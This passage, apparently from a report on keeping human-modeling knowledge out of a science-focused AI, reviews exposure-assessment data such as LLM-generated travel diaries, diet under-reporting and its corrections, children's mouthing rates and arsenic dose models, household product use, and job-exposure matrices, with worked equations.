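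The score also leaves out how long each trip takes. Golrokh Amin and colleagues print three sample diaries, chosen to illustrate coherent output and not to represent the whole set. Each includes a 4.8-mile car trip, and these trips take 45, 50 and 55 minutes. In the survey, the average trip covered 5.1 miles in about 16 minutes. The three invented residents spend 2.25 to 2.5 hours a day in their cars, while real respondents spent about an hour traveling. An assessor who used such diaries would badly overestimate exposure to traffic fumes. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and newer models may not make this mistake.

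Golrokh Amin and colleagues read too much into the better results on trip purpose when they take them as evidence that the model captures the "why" of travel. A purpose in these diaries is a label such as "grocery shopping", much like CHAD's activity codes, and a system can choose plausible labels without modeling what the person wanted.

*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) used language models to fill in missing answers in a survey on disaster preparedness, which included questions on routine time use. For the time-use questions, demographic traits and the model's general knowledge were enough. Adding examples from similar respondents and a cue about the person's vulnerability changed the error by less than 0.05 of a step on the answer scale. These additions helped on another set of questions, where people with the same demographics differ more. In one of four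 tests, they cut the average overestimate from 0.353 to 0.164 of a step. Daily routine seems relatively easy to predict, and a language model has learned much of it before it is given any diary data.

A model can match people's averages without making the same trade-offs. For example, two systems could both assign eight hours to sleep but respond very differently to a pay rise. *XChoice* (2026) presents a way to check this, using data from 4,307 respondents to the American Time Use Survey, the source of most of CHAD's diaries. It divides the day into work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else, then estimates the preferences implied by people's choices and compares them with those implied by a language model's choices. Researchers have to infer a language model's priorities from its output, whereas ABMHAP's designers had to write their agent's priorities into the code, where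 anyone can read them.

Some generators learn written reasons along with the schedules. *ActivityEditor* (2026) tests its method on the 2017 National Household Travel Survey, which covers about 264,000 people, and describes each person by 12 social and demographic traits. It uses GPT-5.2, a much larger general model, as a "teacher" that writes out step-by-step reasoning for training. Because the trips come from the survey, the training set might look like transport data, but a system trained on it would also learn GPT-5.2's explanations of why people do things.

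This makes language models a poor choice for simulating the people inside a STEM AI, if the aim is to keep knowledge of psychology out of it. Some researchers train models on psychology experiments, but even without that training, a general model contains the information that people fear embarrassment or trust a friend more than a company. The model that writes a resident's trip to work could also write a letter persuading the resident to take the bus. ABMHAP's agents can't be used this way, and a developer can inspect every rule they follow.

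A developer could instead run the language model separately and give the STEM AI only the diaries, as codes and times without reasons. The AI would then receive roughly what CHAD already contains, but with a less certain connection to real people. It would have no way to identify a 50-minute drive to a shop five miles away as the language model's mistake rather than a normal trip in Connecticut.

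## Diet surveys and the correction of misreported eating

CHAD records a meal as minutes spent in a kitchen or restaurant, but not the food eaten. To estimate how much pesticide or mercury people swallow, assessors need diet surveys, which record what people ate and how much. The answers are often wrong, usually because people report less food than they eat. Nutrition researchers have spent decades finding and correcting such reports. These corrections are relevant to the question of human models because they could include a theory of why people leave things out, for example out of shame or a wish to please the interviewer.

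### How surveys record food

Researchers mostly use three instruments. In a 24-hour recall, people tell an interviewer or a website everything they ate and drank the previous day. In a food record, they write down each item as they eat it, usually for several days. On a food frequency questionnaire, they mark how often they usually eat each item on a long list. The recall relies on what *Effects of social approval bias on self-reported fruit and vegetable consumption* calls specific memory, of particular occasions of eating, while the questionnaire relies on generic memory, a general impression of one's own diet.

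The U.S. government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) uses the recall. In the 2017–2018 round, an interviewer took one recall in person and a second by telephone some days later. Interviewers follow a Department of Agriculture script that covers the day in five passes. In one pass, they go through a list of foods that people tend to forget, such as snacks, sweets and drinks. Britain's National Diet and Nutrition Survey used a four-day food record for most of the 2010s.

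To turn a day's food into a dose, the assessor applies the dose equation to each food and adds up the results:

Dose = Σ (residue in the food × amount eaten) / body weight

The residue figures come from laboratory tests of food samples. Since pesticide limits apply to crops, EPA first breaks dishes down into ingredients, so a pizza becomes wheat, tomatoes, milk and so on.

In an invented example, a 15 kg child eats 150 g of apple containing 0.02 mg of a pesticide per kilogram and drinks 200 g of juice containing 0.005 mg per kilogram. The apple contributes 3 µg and the juice 1 µg, which gives a dose of 0.27 µg per kilogram of body weight. If the child's father forgets to report the juice, the calculated dose falls to 0.20 µg per kilogram, so under-reporting makes food look safer than it is.

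### Measuring energy use with labeled water

A second survey is a weak check on the first. *Intake Biomarkers for Nutrition and Health* (2024) warns that self-reports may share biases, in which case they can agree and all be wrong. Ravelli and Schoeller (2020), in *Traditional Self-Reported Dietary Instruments Are Prone to Inaccuracies*, report that the three self-report instruments agree well with one another but all show systematic errors against physical measurements. Researchers therefore need a check that doesn't depend on what people say, like a urine test for smoking or drug use.

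For energy, the check is doubly labeled water. A volunteer drinks water in which some of the hydrogen is deuterium and some of the oxygen is oxygen-18, heavier forms of the ordinary atoms. Over the next two weeks, the deuterium leaves the body as water. The oxygen-18 leaves as water too, but also in the carbon dioxide that the person breathes out, so it disappears faster. The difference between the two rates shows how much carbon dioxide the body has produced. In simplified form:

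CO₂ per day = (N / 2) × (k_O − k_H)

Here N is the amount of water in the body, in moles, and k_O and k_H are the fractions of the oxygen and hydrogen labels that the body loses each day. The formula divides by 2 because each molecule of carbon dioxide carries two oxygen atoms. Someone with 2,000 moles of body water (36 kg) who loses 12% of the oxygen label and 10% of the hydrogen label a day produces 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 moles of carbon dioxide, or about 450 liters. On an ordinary diet, that means using about 10.8 megajoules (MJ), or 2,600 kcal, a day. If the person's weight is steady, they must be eating about that much. Bajunaid, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive equation derived from 6,497 doubly labelled water measurements*, put the method's analytical error at about 7%. The method measures only total energy, so it can't show which foods someone left out.

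The National Cancer Institute's OPEN study (Observing Protein and Energy Nutrition) compared self-reports with this measurement. It enrolled 484 Americans aged 40 to 69, none of them on a weight-loss diet, and 451 completed the labeled water test. Participants completed two 24-hour recalls and a food frequency questionnaire. According to *Enhancing Capacity for Food and Nutrient Intake Assessment in Population Sciences Research*, men under-reported their energy intake by up to 14% on the recalls and 36% on the questionnaire. Subar and colleagues, who published the results in 2003, found slightly larger gaps for women, of up to 20% and 38%. Participants also under-reported protein, but by less.

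*Validity of Dietary Assessment Methods* (Burrows, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 59 labeled water studies with 6,298 adults. Most of the studies found significant under-reporting.

Newer technology has at best reduced the problem. In *Validity and reliability of an online self-report 24-h dietary recall method (Intake24)*, people who filled in recalls online reported eating an average of 9.2 MJ a day but used 11.7 MJ. *Assessing daily energy intake in adult women* tested a phone app that recognizes food. The app's average was 12.8% below the labeled water figure, compared with 22.9% for an ordinary recall. The recall's average combines errors in both directions, since the recall was too high for 10 of the 30 women and too low for the other 20.

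### The Goldberg cut-off

Labeled water costs too much for a national survey, so researchers usually compare the energy a person reports eating with the energy their body would need. Goldberg and colleagues introduced this method in *Critical evaluation of energy intake data using fundamental principles of energy physiology* (1991), and Black revised it in 2000.

People whose weight is stable eat as much energy as they use. Dividing both quantities by the basal metabolic rate, the energy a body uses at complete rest, gives

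energy intake / basal rate = energy use / basal rate.

The ratio on the right is the physical activity level (PAL), and 1.55 is a common assumption for adults who aren't very active. Even a careful and honest respondent won't report exactly 1.55 times the basal rate on a given day, for three reasons. The method measures each as a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean:

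- People eat more on some days than on others (23%, which shrinks as the number of days, d, grows).
- The assessor usually estimates the basal rate from age, sex and body size (8.5%).
- People differ in how active they are (15%).

If these sources of variation are independent, their squares add up:

S = √(23²/d + 8.5² + 15²)

For a single day, S = √(529 + 72.25 + 225) ≈ 28.7%. The limits lie two standard deviations from the expected ratio, so they should include about 95% of accurate reports. Because the errors multiply, the calculation uses an exponential. For one person and one day:

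Lower limit = 1.55 × exp(−2 × 0.287) ≈ 1.55 × 0.563 ≈ 0.87

Upper limit = 1.55 × exp(2 × 0.287) ≈ 2.75

A woman with a basal metabolic rate of 5.9 MJ a day is expected to eat about 9.1 MJ. The method classifies her as an under-reporter if she reports less than about 5.1 MJ, or 1,230 kcal.

*Misreporting of Energy Intake in the 2007 Australian Children's Survey* uses the same three constants and credits Black with estimating them from several studies. *The effect of different methods to identify, and scenarios used to address* also credits Black with the 8.5% and the 15%. The figure for daily variation in eating depends on the group. *Limited validity of an AI-powered app for dietary assessment in females* (2026) gives Black's values for adult women as 26% for eating and 14.9% for activity. Using these values would lower the one-day limit from 0.87 to 0.83.

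The cut-off misses a good deal of under-reporting. Seven days of data raise the lower limit only to 1.05, and even unlimited days would raise it only to about 1.10, because basal rate and activity would still be uncertain. Someone who eats 1.55 times their basal rate but reports 1.15 every day has left out a quarter of their food and still passes. *Bias in nutrition-health associations is not eliminated by excluding extreme reporters* found, with both real and simulated data, that discarding the reports that fail still leaves bias in the estimated links between diet and health.

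### An equation from thousands of measurements

Bajunaid and colleagues dropped the assumed activity level and predicted energy use directly. They fitted an equation to 5,899 labeled water measurements of people aged 4 to 96 and kept another 598 to test it. The inputs are weight, height, age, sex, self-reported ethnicity and local elevation. The equation explains about 70% of the variation in the logarithm of energy use, and 94.6% of the test measurements fell within its 95% limits. Three machine learning methods did no better.

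For a woman of 45 who is 165 cm tall, weighs 70 kg and lives 100 m above sea level, with no ethnicity recorded, the equation gives 9.6 MJ a day, with limits of 5.6 and 15.6 MJ. If she has the basal rate of 5.9 MJ used above and reports eating 5.4 MJ, her report passes the one-day Goldberg test but falls below the equation's lower limit.

Bajunaid and colleagues then applied the equation to 18,567 people in NHANES and the British survey, and found that 27.4% of the reports were implausible. Of these roughly 5,100 reports, only about 100 were too high. The Goldberg cut-off found 16.7% under-reporting on average and Black's version 23.4%. When the article first came out, it gave a misreporting rate of more than 50%. Bajunaid, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, explain that they had put kilojoules into formulas meant for megajoules. The corrected shares of reports below the lower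 limit are:

| | NHANES | British survey |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Women | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Boys | 19.0% | 17.4% |
| Girls | 14.3% | 15.6% |

An implausible report may still be accurate, since the person may have been ill or dieting, and about 5% of accurate reports will fall outside the limits by chance. But if unusual days were the main cause, averaging several days should bring more people within the limits. Bajunaid and colleagues tried this in both surveys and it made no difference, so most of these people probably under-report consistently.

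### Why people under-report

Some errors in diet surveys are unintentional. People forget snacks, misjudge portions, and may not know what went into a meal someone else cooked. Keeping a food record can also change what people eat, since someone who has to write down every biscuit may decide to skip one. The record is then accurate but doesn't represent the person's usual diet.

Misreporting also has social causes. *Effects of social approval bias* distinguishes social desirability, the tendency to answer in ways that avoid criticism, from social approval, the tendency to seek praise. It cites an experiment by Kristal and colleagues in which undergraduates who had seen a short message about fats and health reported eating significantly less fat than those who had not.

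Body weight strongly predicts under-reporting of food intake. Bajunaid and colleagues found no average gap between reported intake and predicted energy use at a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters) of about 15 to 20. At a BMI of 40, the gap was 4 to 5 MJ a day in adults and 8 to 9 MJ in children. Forgetting doesn't seem to fully explain this. *The Influence of Social Desirability on Sexual Behavior Surveys*, a review that uses diet research for comparison, cites a study in which people with obesity also under-reported high-calorie foods when they took an inventory of the food in their homes.

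When parents or other carers reported what very young children ate, the reports matched expected intake or slightly exceeded it. Underreporting appeared as children began to answer for themselves and reached adult levels by age 16. Either embarrassment or children's poorer sense of portion sizes could explain this.

People also under-report some foods more than others. Adults tend to leave out sweets, desserts and fatty foods, which they regard as unhealthy. In both surveys, people whose reported total was too low described diets with proportionally more protein and less fat. Some contaminants build up in fat, so scaling up every food on a person's list by the same percentage would still underestimate the dose from fatty foods.

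Bajunaid and colleagues recount that for decades many researchers took diet reports at face value and concluded that people with obesity ate very little, so something must be wrong with how their bodies used energy. Later measurements showed that their energy use was not low. An AI that knew physiology but took diet surveys literally could make the same mistake.

### A study of social desirability

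Mossavar-Rahmani, Tinker and colleagues (2013), in *Factors relating to eating style, social desirability, body image and eating meals*, compared women's desire to make a good impression with errors in their diet reports. They gave labeled water to 450 postmenopausal women from the Women's Health Initiative, a large U.S. health study, and collected food frequency questionnaires, four-day food records and dietary recalls. The women also answered 33 true-or-false items from a standard social desirability scale.

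Women in the highest third of social desirability scores under-reported energy on the food frequency questionnaire more than women in the lowest third. After allowing for age, BMI and ethnicity, their ratio of reported energy intake to measured energy use was about 16% lower (regression coefficient −0.174 on a logarithmic scale; exp(−0.174) ≈ 0.84). For protein the difference was about 13%.

Eating at home mattered about as much. Women who ate the largest share of their meals at home reported about 20% more energy, relative to the measurement, than women who ate the smallest share, possibly because people who cook know what is in their food.

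The sample limits how far these results apply. The women were older, more than half had a college degree, and most had high social desirability scores. Only four scored in the range that the scale's creators called low, so the lowest third consisted almost entirely of women with medium scores.

### Adjusting a figure or modeling a person

The correction methods in use require only statistics. They can, for example, raise the reported figures of groups that usually under-report. A correction could instead represent the respondent's reasoning, such as when she knows she ate cake but doesn't mention it because she expects the interviewer to disapprove.

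The Goldberg cut-off and the 2025 equation use data on people's bodies and the normal variation in energy intake or expenditure, so their results do not depend on whether people omitted food deliberately or forgot it. The causes of misreporting are also hard to separate, and *Measurement error in total energy intake in the United Kingdom* (2025) lists both conscious and unconscious ones.

The method that comes closest to including psychology is calibration, in which researchers use labeled water in a small group to learn how to correct reports in a larger one. Mossavar-Rahmani and colleagues describe reporting with this model:

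Q = S₀ + S₁Z + S₂V + S₃VZ + r + u

Q is the logarithm of reported intake, and Z is the logarithm of true intake. V stands for traits such as age, BMI and social desirability. The S terms are numbers that the researchers estimate from the data, r is an error specific to each person, and u is random error. To correct the reported intake, the researchers fit a regression that predicts the labeled water result from Q and V.

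This model records social desirability only as low, medium or high. Suppose two women both eat 9 MJ a day, and the one with the low score reports 7 MJ. Based on the coefficient, the one with the high score would report about 5.9 MJ, so the statistician has to raise her figure by a further 19%. The calculation uses no information about what she believed, wanted or was hiding, and it would be the same if the scores came from a blood test.

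Leaving out the psychological data would make little difference. In equations that combined all three instruments with age, BMI and ethnicity, adding social desirability, body image, three measures of eating style and meals at home explained only about 2% more of the variation in measured energy. The improvement was statistically significant for protein as a share of energy, but not for energy or protein itself. The paper's title, which refers to greater precision, therefore somewhat overstates the contribution of these factors.

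*Comparison of Two Methods* uses simpler corrections. It builds two statistical models of under-reporting on the OPEN data and applies them to NHANES recalls. This assumes that NHANES respondents misreport in the same way as the OPEN participants, 82% of whom were white and not Hispanic. The assumption could also fail over time. After a campaign against sugar, people might eat less of it or merely admit to less, and researchers using an old correction couldn't tell which. Someone who understood why people seek approval might foresee this problem. Researchers can also detect a change in overall under-reporting, without knowing why people misreport, by repeating the labeled water test with new volunteers.

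People do use psychological knowledge earlier, when they design the survey. The NHANES script, for example, includes a list of commonly forgotten foods. But an AI that receives the finished intake figures doesn't need that knowledge.

In the four grades of behavioral knowledge, corrected population intakes are behavioral statistics, the recalls are individual records, and the finding that a message about fat lowers reported fat intake is a response rule. None of these is a model of a mind, but a dataset that pairs reports with measurements shows where people make mistakes, so it is closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant fear than a table of water intake is. A capable learner might infer from it that people, particularly heavy people, are ashamed of eating sweets.

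A developer could avoid much of this by correcting the intakes first and giving the AI only the results, without the original reports or personality scores. The AI could then calculate doses without seeing how far each person's account differed from the measurement. The figures for individual foods would still be uncertain, because labeled water can correct only the total intake.

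## Children's mouthing and the use of household products

Small children swallow dust, pesticide residue and metals from their hands and toys, which diet surveys don't record. Adults come into contact with many of the same chemicals when they clean a bathroom or spray for ants. To estimate a child's exposure, assessors mostly need to count how often the child puts hands or objects in their mouth. An adult's exposure depends on how they use a product, which can depend on whether they read the label and believed it.

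### Filming small children

EPA defines mouthing as any contact between the mouth and an object, including fingers, other than eating and drinking. Researchers collect data on it by taking notes while watching a child, filming the child and coding the film later, or asking the parents.

In a 1992 study of 92 children in Washington State, parents and trained observers watched the same child together. They wore headphones that marked the time, and every 15 seconds they noted what the child's mouth was touching. The parents and observers agreed in 60% of cases on which children mouthed most and least. Live observers get tired and disagree with one another, so in 1993 another group of researchers filmed four farmworkers' children in California with a hand-held camera for 31 hours. They counted an average of 13 hand-to-mouth contacts an hour.

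When filmed, some children play-act for the camera or turn away from it, and a crew may have to stop filming to keep an unsupervised child out of danger. Questionnaires avoid these problems but are less accurate. In New Jersey, researchers filmed ten children at home and compared the films with what the parents said. Children whose parents reported hand-mouthing "almost never" mouthed their hands somewhat less than those whose parents said "sometimes", but parents' answers about object-mouthing had little relation to the behavior on film. In a Texas study of 52 children, parents' answers did not correlate strongly with the films for either hands or objects. Comparing parents' answers with films therefore shows what parents fail to notice, much as the labeled water studies show how much people leave out of their diet reports.

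In *Analysis of durations and frequencies of mouthing behaviors in children*, Adelabu, Fayad-Martinez and colleagues (2026) filmed children at home without a camera crew. They mounted up to six 360-degree cameras in each of 99 homes in Arizona, Florida and North Carolina, then left the family alone for three to four hours. Trained coders watched the footage and logged the duration, surface (about two dozen kinds) and room for each contact. Coding was still hard, and when a second person recoded 58 half-hour segments as a check, 18 of them differed enough that the team had to redo them.

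### How often hands reach the mouth

EPA takes its recommended hand-to-mouth frequencies from *A Meta‐Analysis of Children's Hand‐to‐Mouth Frequency Data for Estimating Nondietary Ingestion Exposure* (Xue, Zartarian and colleagues, 2007), which pooled nine studies with 429 children and more than 2,000 hours of observation. The table gives contacts per hour from that analysis and, for comparison, the average for hands from the 2026 study.

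| Age | Indoors: average | Indoors: 95th percentile | Outdoors: average | Outdoors: 95th percentile | Adelabu and colleagues, indoors: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to <6 months | 28 | 65 | – | – | – |
| 6 to <12 months | 19 | 52 | 15 | 47 | 5.8 |
| 1 to <2 years | 20 | 63 | 14 | 42 | 9.6 |
| 2 to <3 years | 13 | 37 | 5 | 20 | 6.5 |
| 3 to <6 years | 15 | 54 | 9 | 36 | 6.7 |
| 6 to <11 years | 7 | 21 | 3 | 12 | – |

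Xue and colleagues found that children put their hands in their mouths more often indoors than outdoors and less often as they get older, though the average does not fall from every age group to the next. Sex made no significant difference. They estimated variability at about 60% between children and about 30% within one child, so frequent mouthing is partly a lasting habit, like the outdoor habits in the ozone model. *Exploring Global Exposure Factors Resources for Use in Consumer Exposure Assessments* reports that children who mouth objects often do not necessarily mouth their hands often.

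The 2026 figures for hands are a third to a half of EPA's, and they show no significant trend with age. Differences in counting may explain part of the gap. For example, when a child had two things in the mouth at once, Adelabu and colleagues' coders logged only the one likely to carry more dirt. The absence of a camera crew might also matter. EPA rates confidence in its own figures as "low" because the samples were small and the filming sessions short. EPA has been updating its handbook chapter by chapter since 2017, but its chapter list still dates the mouthing chapter to October 2011.

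Averages hide how much children differ. Xue and colleagues found that a Weibull distribution fits the data best. Under this distribution, the share of children with more than f contacts an hour is

exp(−(f / s)^k),

where s sets the scale and k the shape. When k is below 1, many children have low values and a few have very high ones. Barraj, Tsuji and Scrafford (2007), in *The SHEDS-Wood Model*, list the values that EPA used in a model of playground exposure, k = 0.73 and s = 6.93, which came from a study of 20 children. With these values the average is about 8 contacts an hour. But 22% of children make less than one contact an hour, and 11% make more than 20.

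### From the hand to a dose

A simple version of the hand-to-mouth calculation is

Dose = (L × H × M × S × N × T) / BW.

The example below is an 18-month-old boy who plays for an hour a day on wood treated with arsenic. His weight and hand size, and most of the other values, come from formulas in Barraj and colleagues.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Residue on the skin of the hand | 0.033 µg/cm² |
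| H | Area of one hand | 164 cm² |
| M | Share of the hand that goes into the mouth | 0.13 |
| S | Share of the residue there that the mouth removes | 0.78 |
| N | Contacts per hour (EPA's outdoor average) | 14 |
| T | Hours of play per day | 1 |
| BW | Body weight | 11.7 kg |

The part of the hand in his mouth measures about 21 cm², slightly more than one finger, and carries 0.70 µg of arsenic. Saliva and sucking remove 0.55 µg at each contact. Fourteen contacts add up to 7.7 µg, or 0.66 µg per kilogram of body weight. Only some of that passes from the gut into the blood.

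This calculation assumes that the boy touches the wood again and picks up fresh residue after each time he puts his fingers in his mouth. Suppose he instead sits down on a blanket and puts the same two fingers in his mouth 14 times. He can't swallow more than the 0.70 µg that was on them, so his dose is at most 0.06 µg/kg, less than a tenth of the first figure. The order of events therefore matters as much as the number of contacts, and washing his hands would reduce his dose more before he sucks his fingers than after. To capture that order, modelers need records of what each child touched and when.

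The formula also ignores how long each contact lasts. A thumb that stays in the mouth for ten minutes counts as one contact, and EPA recommends no values for the duration of hand-mouthing because its method does not use them. Adelabu and colleagues argue that models should include duration because it fell with age in their study, while frequency did not. The median duration, which includes mouthing of food, bottles and pacifiers, fell from about 19 minutes an hour in the youngest group to 5 in the oldest.

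Where nobody has filmed children of a given age, modelers use what they know about child development. *Model based prediction of age-specific soil and dust ingestion rates for children* takes its frequencies for ages three months to three years from the meta-analysis and extrapolates to other ages using pediatric guidance. An AI would get these estimates mixed in with observations, as it would the CHAD coders' guesses.

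### Arsenic on playground equipment

For decades, manufacturers treated outdoor wood with chromated copper arsenate (CCA) to protect it from rot and insects. They stopped making CCA-treated wood for residential use in 2003, but existing decks and playsets remained. EPA built SHEDS-Wood to estimate how much arsenic children absorbed from these structures. It is one of the Stochastic Human Exposure and Dose Simulation (SHEDS) models that use CHAD's time diaries. The later SHEDS-Multimedia applies the same approach to food, household surfaces and other sources.

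SHEDS-Wood gives each simulated child the diaries of real children aged one to six. A diary can show that a child was in a park but not whether the child touched a climbing frame, so the program draws those contacts at random. Residue stays on the skin until the child absorbs it, swallows it or washes it off. In *A Probabilistic Arsenic Exposure Assessment for Children Who Contact CCA‐Treated Playsets*, Zartarian, Xue and colleagues (2006) found that in most scenarios children got more arsenic from residue on their hands than by any other route.

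Chen, Mottl and colleagues (2008) converted the doses into cancer risks for EPA in *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Children Who Contact CCA-Treated Playsets and Decks*. The highest risks were for children in warm climates who used both playsets and decks. Their average lifetime risk was 4.2 in 100,000, and about 9% of them had a risk above 1 in 10,000. For playsets alone in cold climates, the average was 1.3 in 100,000. These figures apply only to children who often play on treated wood, and they use a deliberately high estimate of arsenic's potency.

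Four inputs most influenced the result: the amount of residue on the wood, the share of it that transfers to skin, the share of the hand that goes into the mouth, and hand washing. The last two are clearly behavior, but the first two, which look like matters of chemistry, contributed most to the uncertainty.

The transfer of arsenic from wood to hands also depended heavily on behavior. EPA took its values from an experiment in which adult volunteers rubbed treated blocks 20 times with wet hands. Researchers in Edmonton, Canada, later rinsed the hands of 66 children who had just been playing on playgrounds with treated wood. Barraj and colleagues, who worked for the consulting firm Exponent, calculated that a typical child of one to six had about a twentieth as much arsenic per square centimeter of hand as EPA had assumed. When they put the highest value from these children into SHEDS-Wood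 as the limit on skin residue, the average lifetime dose fell to 27% of EPA's estimate.

The Edmonton researchers did not measure the residue on the wood. The children may have licked some arsenic off their hands before the rinse, but Barraj and colleagues calculated that licking could not account for the difference. Chen and colleagues also ran the model with the Edmonton data for playsets in cold climates, and the average risk fell from 13 to 1.3 in a million. This tenfold drop exceeds the total uncertainty they give for the exposure estimate, a factor of three to four. Children do not rub wood the way the volunteers did, so an assessor who treats transfer as a fixed property of wood and skin can get the dose badly wrong.

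Chen and colleagues also modeled children who wash their hands after playing. In the warm-climate scenario with decks, handwashing reduced the average risk by a third, from 4.2 to 2.8 in 100,000. But the handwashing is an assumption of the scenario. Whether a public notice about arsenic would get parents to have their children wash their hands depends on how the parents interpret it.

### What adults do with products

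Assessors have a similar problem with most household products. Someone's exposure to a bathroom cleaner depends on how much they use, how often, in which room, and whether they open a window or wear gloves. Researchers rarely film this and usually have to ask people what they do.

*Study of Use of Products and Exposure-Related Behaviors (SUPERB)* describes a California project that surveyed the same people repeatedly, because most surveys cover too short a period to detect seasonal changes. The project focused on young children, adults with families and older adults, and covered food, activities, and household and personal care products. According to *Residential Pesticide Usage in Older Adults Residing in Central California*, 89% of participants had used insecticides or hired someone to apply them in the past year. Outdoor treatments were the most common (62%), followed by professional services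 (49%), pet products (37%) and indoor treatments (35%). Most people used these products infrequently.

The households with young children answered yearly telephone interviews. *Temporal variation of residential pesticide use and comparison of two survey platforms* reports that 499 of the 1,955 families contacted (about a quarter) agreed to take part. Families who agree to years of questions about chemicals may be more careful with them than families who decline, so the survey could understate careless use.

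As in the time diaries, some of these behavioral statistics are proxies. Someone who buys flea treatment probably has a dog or cat, and diaper cream indicates a baby. A full list of a household's products, with dates, would show a lot about its members' age, health and income.

Exposure models turn answers like these into concentrations. ConsExpo, a program from the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment, has separate models for sprays, evaporating liquids and contact with skin, and it supplies defaults where data on users are missing. One of its simplest models assumes that a substance enters the air of a room all at once and that ventilation then removes it:

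C(t) = (A / V) × exp(−q × t)

Here A is the amount released, V is the volume of the room, and q is the number of times an hour that fresh air replaces the air in the room. Suppose a spray releases 1 g of solvent in a bathroom of 10 m³, so that the concentration starts at 100 mg/m³. Adding up the concentration over the time that the user stays in the room gives the following exposures (the inputs are invented):

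| What the user does | Air changes per hour | Time in the room | Exposure (mg/m³ × hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the window shut and scrubs | 0.5 | 30 minutes | 44 |
| Opens the window and scrubs | 5 | 30 minutes | 18 |
| Keeps the window shut and leaves | 0.5 | 5 minutes | 8 |

The product, amount and room are the same in all three cases. Leaving early reduces exposure more than opening the window does, which may not be obvious without the equation.

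SHEDS-HT (for "high-throughput") is EPA's faster version of the SHEDS approach, for screening large numbers of chemicals. It requires data on how many people use each kind of product, how often and how much they use, and what the product contains. Machine learning can fill some gaps in these data. EPA researchers have trained models to predict a chemical's function in a product, such as fragrance or solvent, from its molecular structure. A developer could safely give such a model to a STEM AI because the model's input is chemistry, but it can't predict human behavior, such as whether anyone opens a window.

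Computer vision could help code behavior. Adelabu and colleagues mention automated methods for coding small movements, which would save people from watching hundreds of hours of film. However, such a system has to process the film itself, and cameras around a house record much more than mouthing, including how parents calm a child or react to a mess. The coded log leaves this out, so a developer could run the coding system separately and pass on only the log, as with diaries written by a language model.

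### Following the label

Product labels carry instructions to ventilate a room, wear gloves, or keep children off a treated lawn until it dries. In the United States, it is illegal to use a pesticide in a way that its label does not allow, but nobody supervises use at home. The SUPERB figures above count applications and don't show whether users followed the instructions.

To follow an instruction, a person has to notice it, understand it, think it worth the trouble and remember it at the right moment. Suppose the label on the spray says to leave the room after five minutes. If 60% of users read it, 80% of those understand it, and half of those who understand it comply, then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 24% follow the label (invented figures). If everyone else stays for half an hour with the window shut, the average exposure is

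0.24 × 8 + 0.76 × 44 ≈ 35 mg/m³ × hours.

To estimate today's average exposure, an assessor needs only the 24% compliance rate, not users' reasons for complying or not. But suppose the manufacturer prints the instruction in larger type and 90% of users now read it. If the new readers comply at the same rate as the old ones, 36% of all users will comply and average exposure will fall to about 31. The new readers may behave differently, however. Some skipped the small print because they have used the spray for years without feeling ill, and larger type won't change their minds. Others had never seen the instruction and will follow it at once. To predict the effect of the new label, the assessor has to know how many users are in each group.

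The manufacturer could find out by testing both labels on volunteers. The resulting response rule might not hold for a different warning or product. Predicting how people will respond to untested labels would require a model of a mind, and a system with one could also write a label that people ignore.

Mouthing also has psychological causes. EPA notes that babies suck for comfort when they are tired or upset, to explore, and to relieve sore gums. In one study in its handbook, researchers analyzed films of four children in detail and found that they did most of their mouthing during quiet activities such as watching television. A learner with minute-by-minute records might therefore infer that a child with a thumb in its mouth for twenty minutes is tired. But calculating the dose doesn't require this inference, because the amount of arsenic on the thumb is the same whether the child is sleepy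 or curious. A toddler can't read a warning on the climbing frame, so the warning can only work through the parent.

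## Job-exposure matrices and what workers do on the job

Some workers breathe far more of a chemical than anyone does at home, and the resulting disease can take decades to appear. To study lung cancer today, an epidemiologist may need to know how much dust a person breathed in 1975, when few employers measured it. Usually only a list of the person's jobs survives. A job-exposure matrix is a table used to estimate exposure from that list.

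### From job titles to exposure

Each row of the matrix is an occupation and each column is an agent, with separate values for different periods because workplaces change. A cell typically holds P, the proportion of workers in the occupation who are exposed, and L, the average level among the exposed workers.

One of the most widely used matrices is Finland's FINJEM. *INTEROCC case–control study*, which used a modified version to study brain tumors, describes the matrix as covering 311 occupations and about 90 agents and other factors, over periods from 1945 to 2003. Finnish occupational hygienists estimated the values from measurements, hazard surveys and their own judgment. The exposure level, L, is an average over working time, so it already accounts for how much of the week workers spend on tasks that expose them. Where the share of workers exposed, P, is below 5%, FINJEM sets the level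 to zero, so it treats a trade in which 4% of workers handle asbestos as unexposed.

A job-exposure matrix can depend more on experts' judgment than on measurement. *Cohort Profile* describes the matrices for Norwegian offshore oil workers employed between 1970 and 2005, for whom most of the available measurements dated from after 1990. Three university experts and five from industry separately judged the likelihood of exposure for 1,836 combinations of carcinogen, job category and period. Such judgments depend on the experts' beliefs about how people did the work and, like the CHAD coders' guesses, end up mixed with the measurements.

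To get a person's cumulative exposure, the epidemiologist multiplies P, L and the number of years in each job, then adds up the jobs. Here is an invented example for wood dust:

| Job | Years | P | L (mg/m³) | Exposure (mg/m³-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawmill worker | 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| School caretaker | 15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total | 25 | | | 3.9 |

The matrix's estimate of 3.9 may not match the exposure of anyone with this work history. If each person is either exposed throughout a job or not at all, the sawmill contributes 5.0 or nothing and the school 4.5 or nothing, so the possible totals are 0, 4.5, 5.0 and 9.5. The estimate is the average of these totals, weighted by how likely each one is.

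### Why group averages do less harm than expected

Assigning every worker the average exposure for their job gives most of them the wrong value. How much this harms a study depends on which of two main types of error it introduces.

In ordinary (or "classical") measurement error, the recorded value scatters around the true one. Suppose each worker wears an air sampler for one day. The reading W is the worker's long-term exposure X plus a chance deviation U, so W = X + U. The highest readings come partly from people who happened to have a dusty day, and their long-term exposure is lower than the reading. Exposures therefore look more spread out than they are, and the same difference in disease seems to come from a larger difference in dust. In a simple linear analysis, the estimated effect shrinks by the factor

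variance of X / (variance of X + variance of U).

If the two variances are equal, the dust looks half as harmful as it is.

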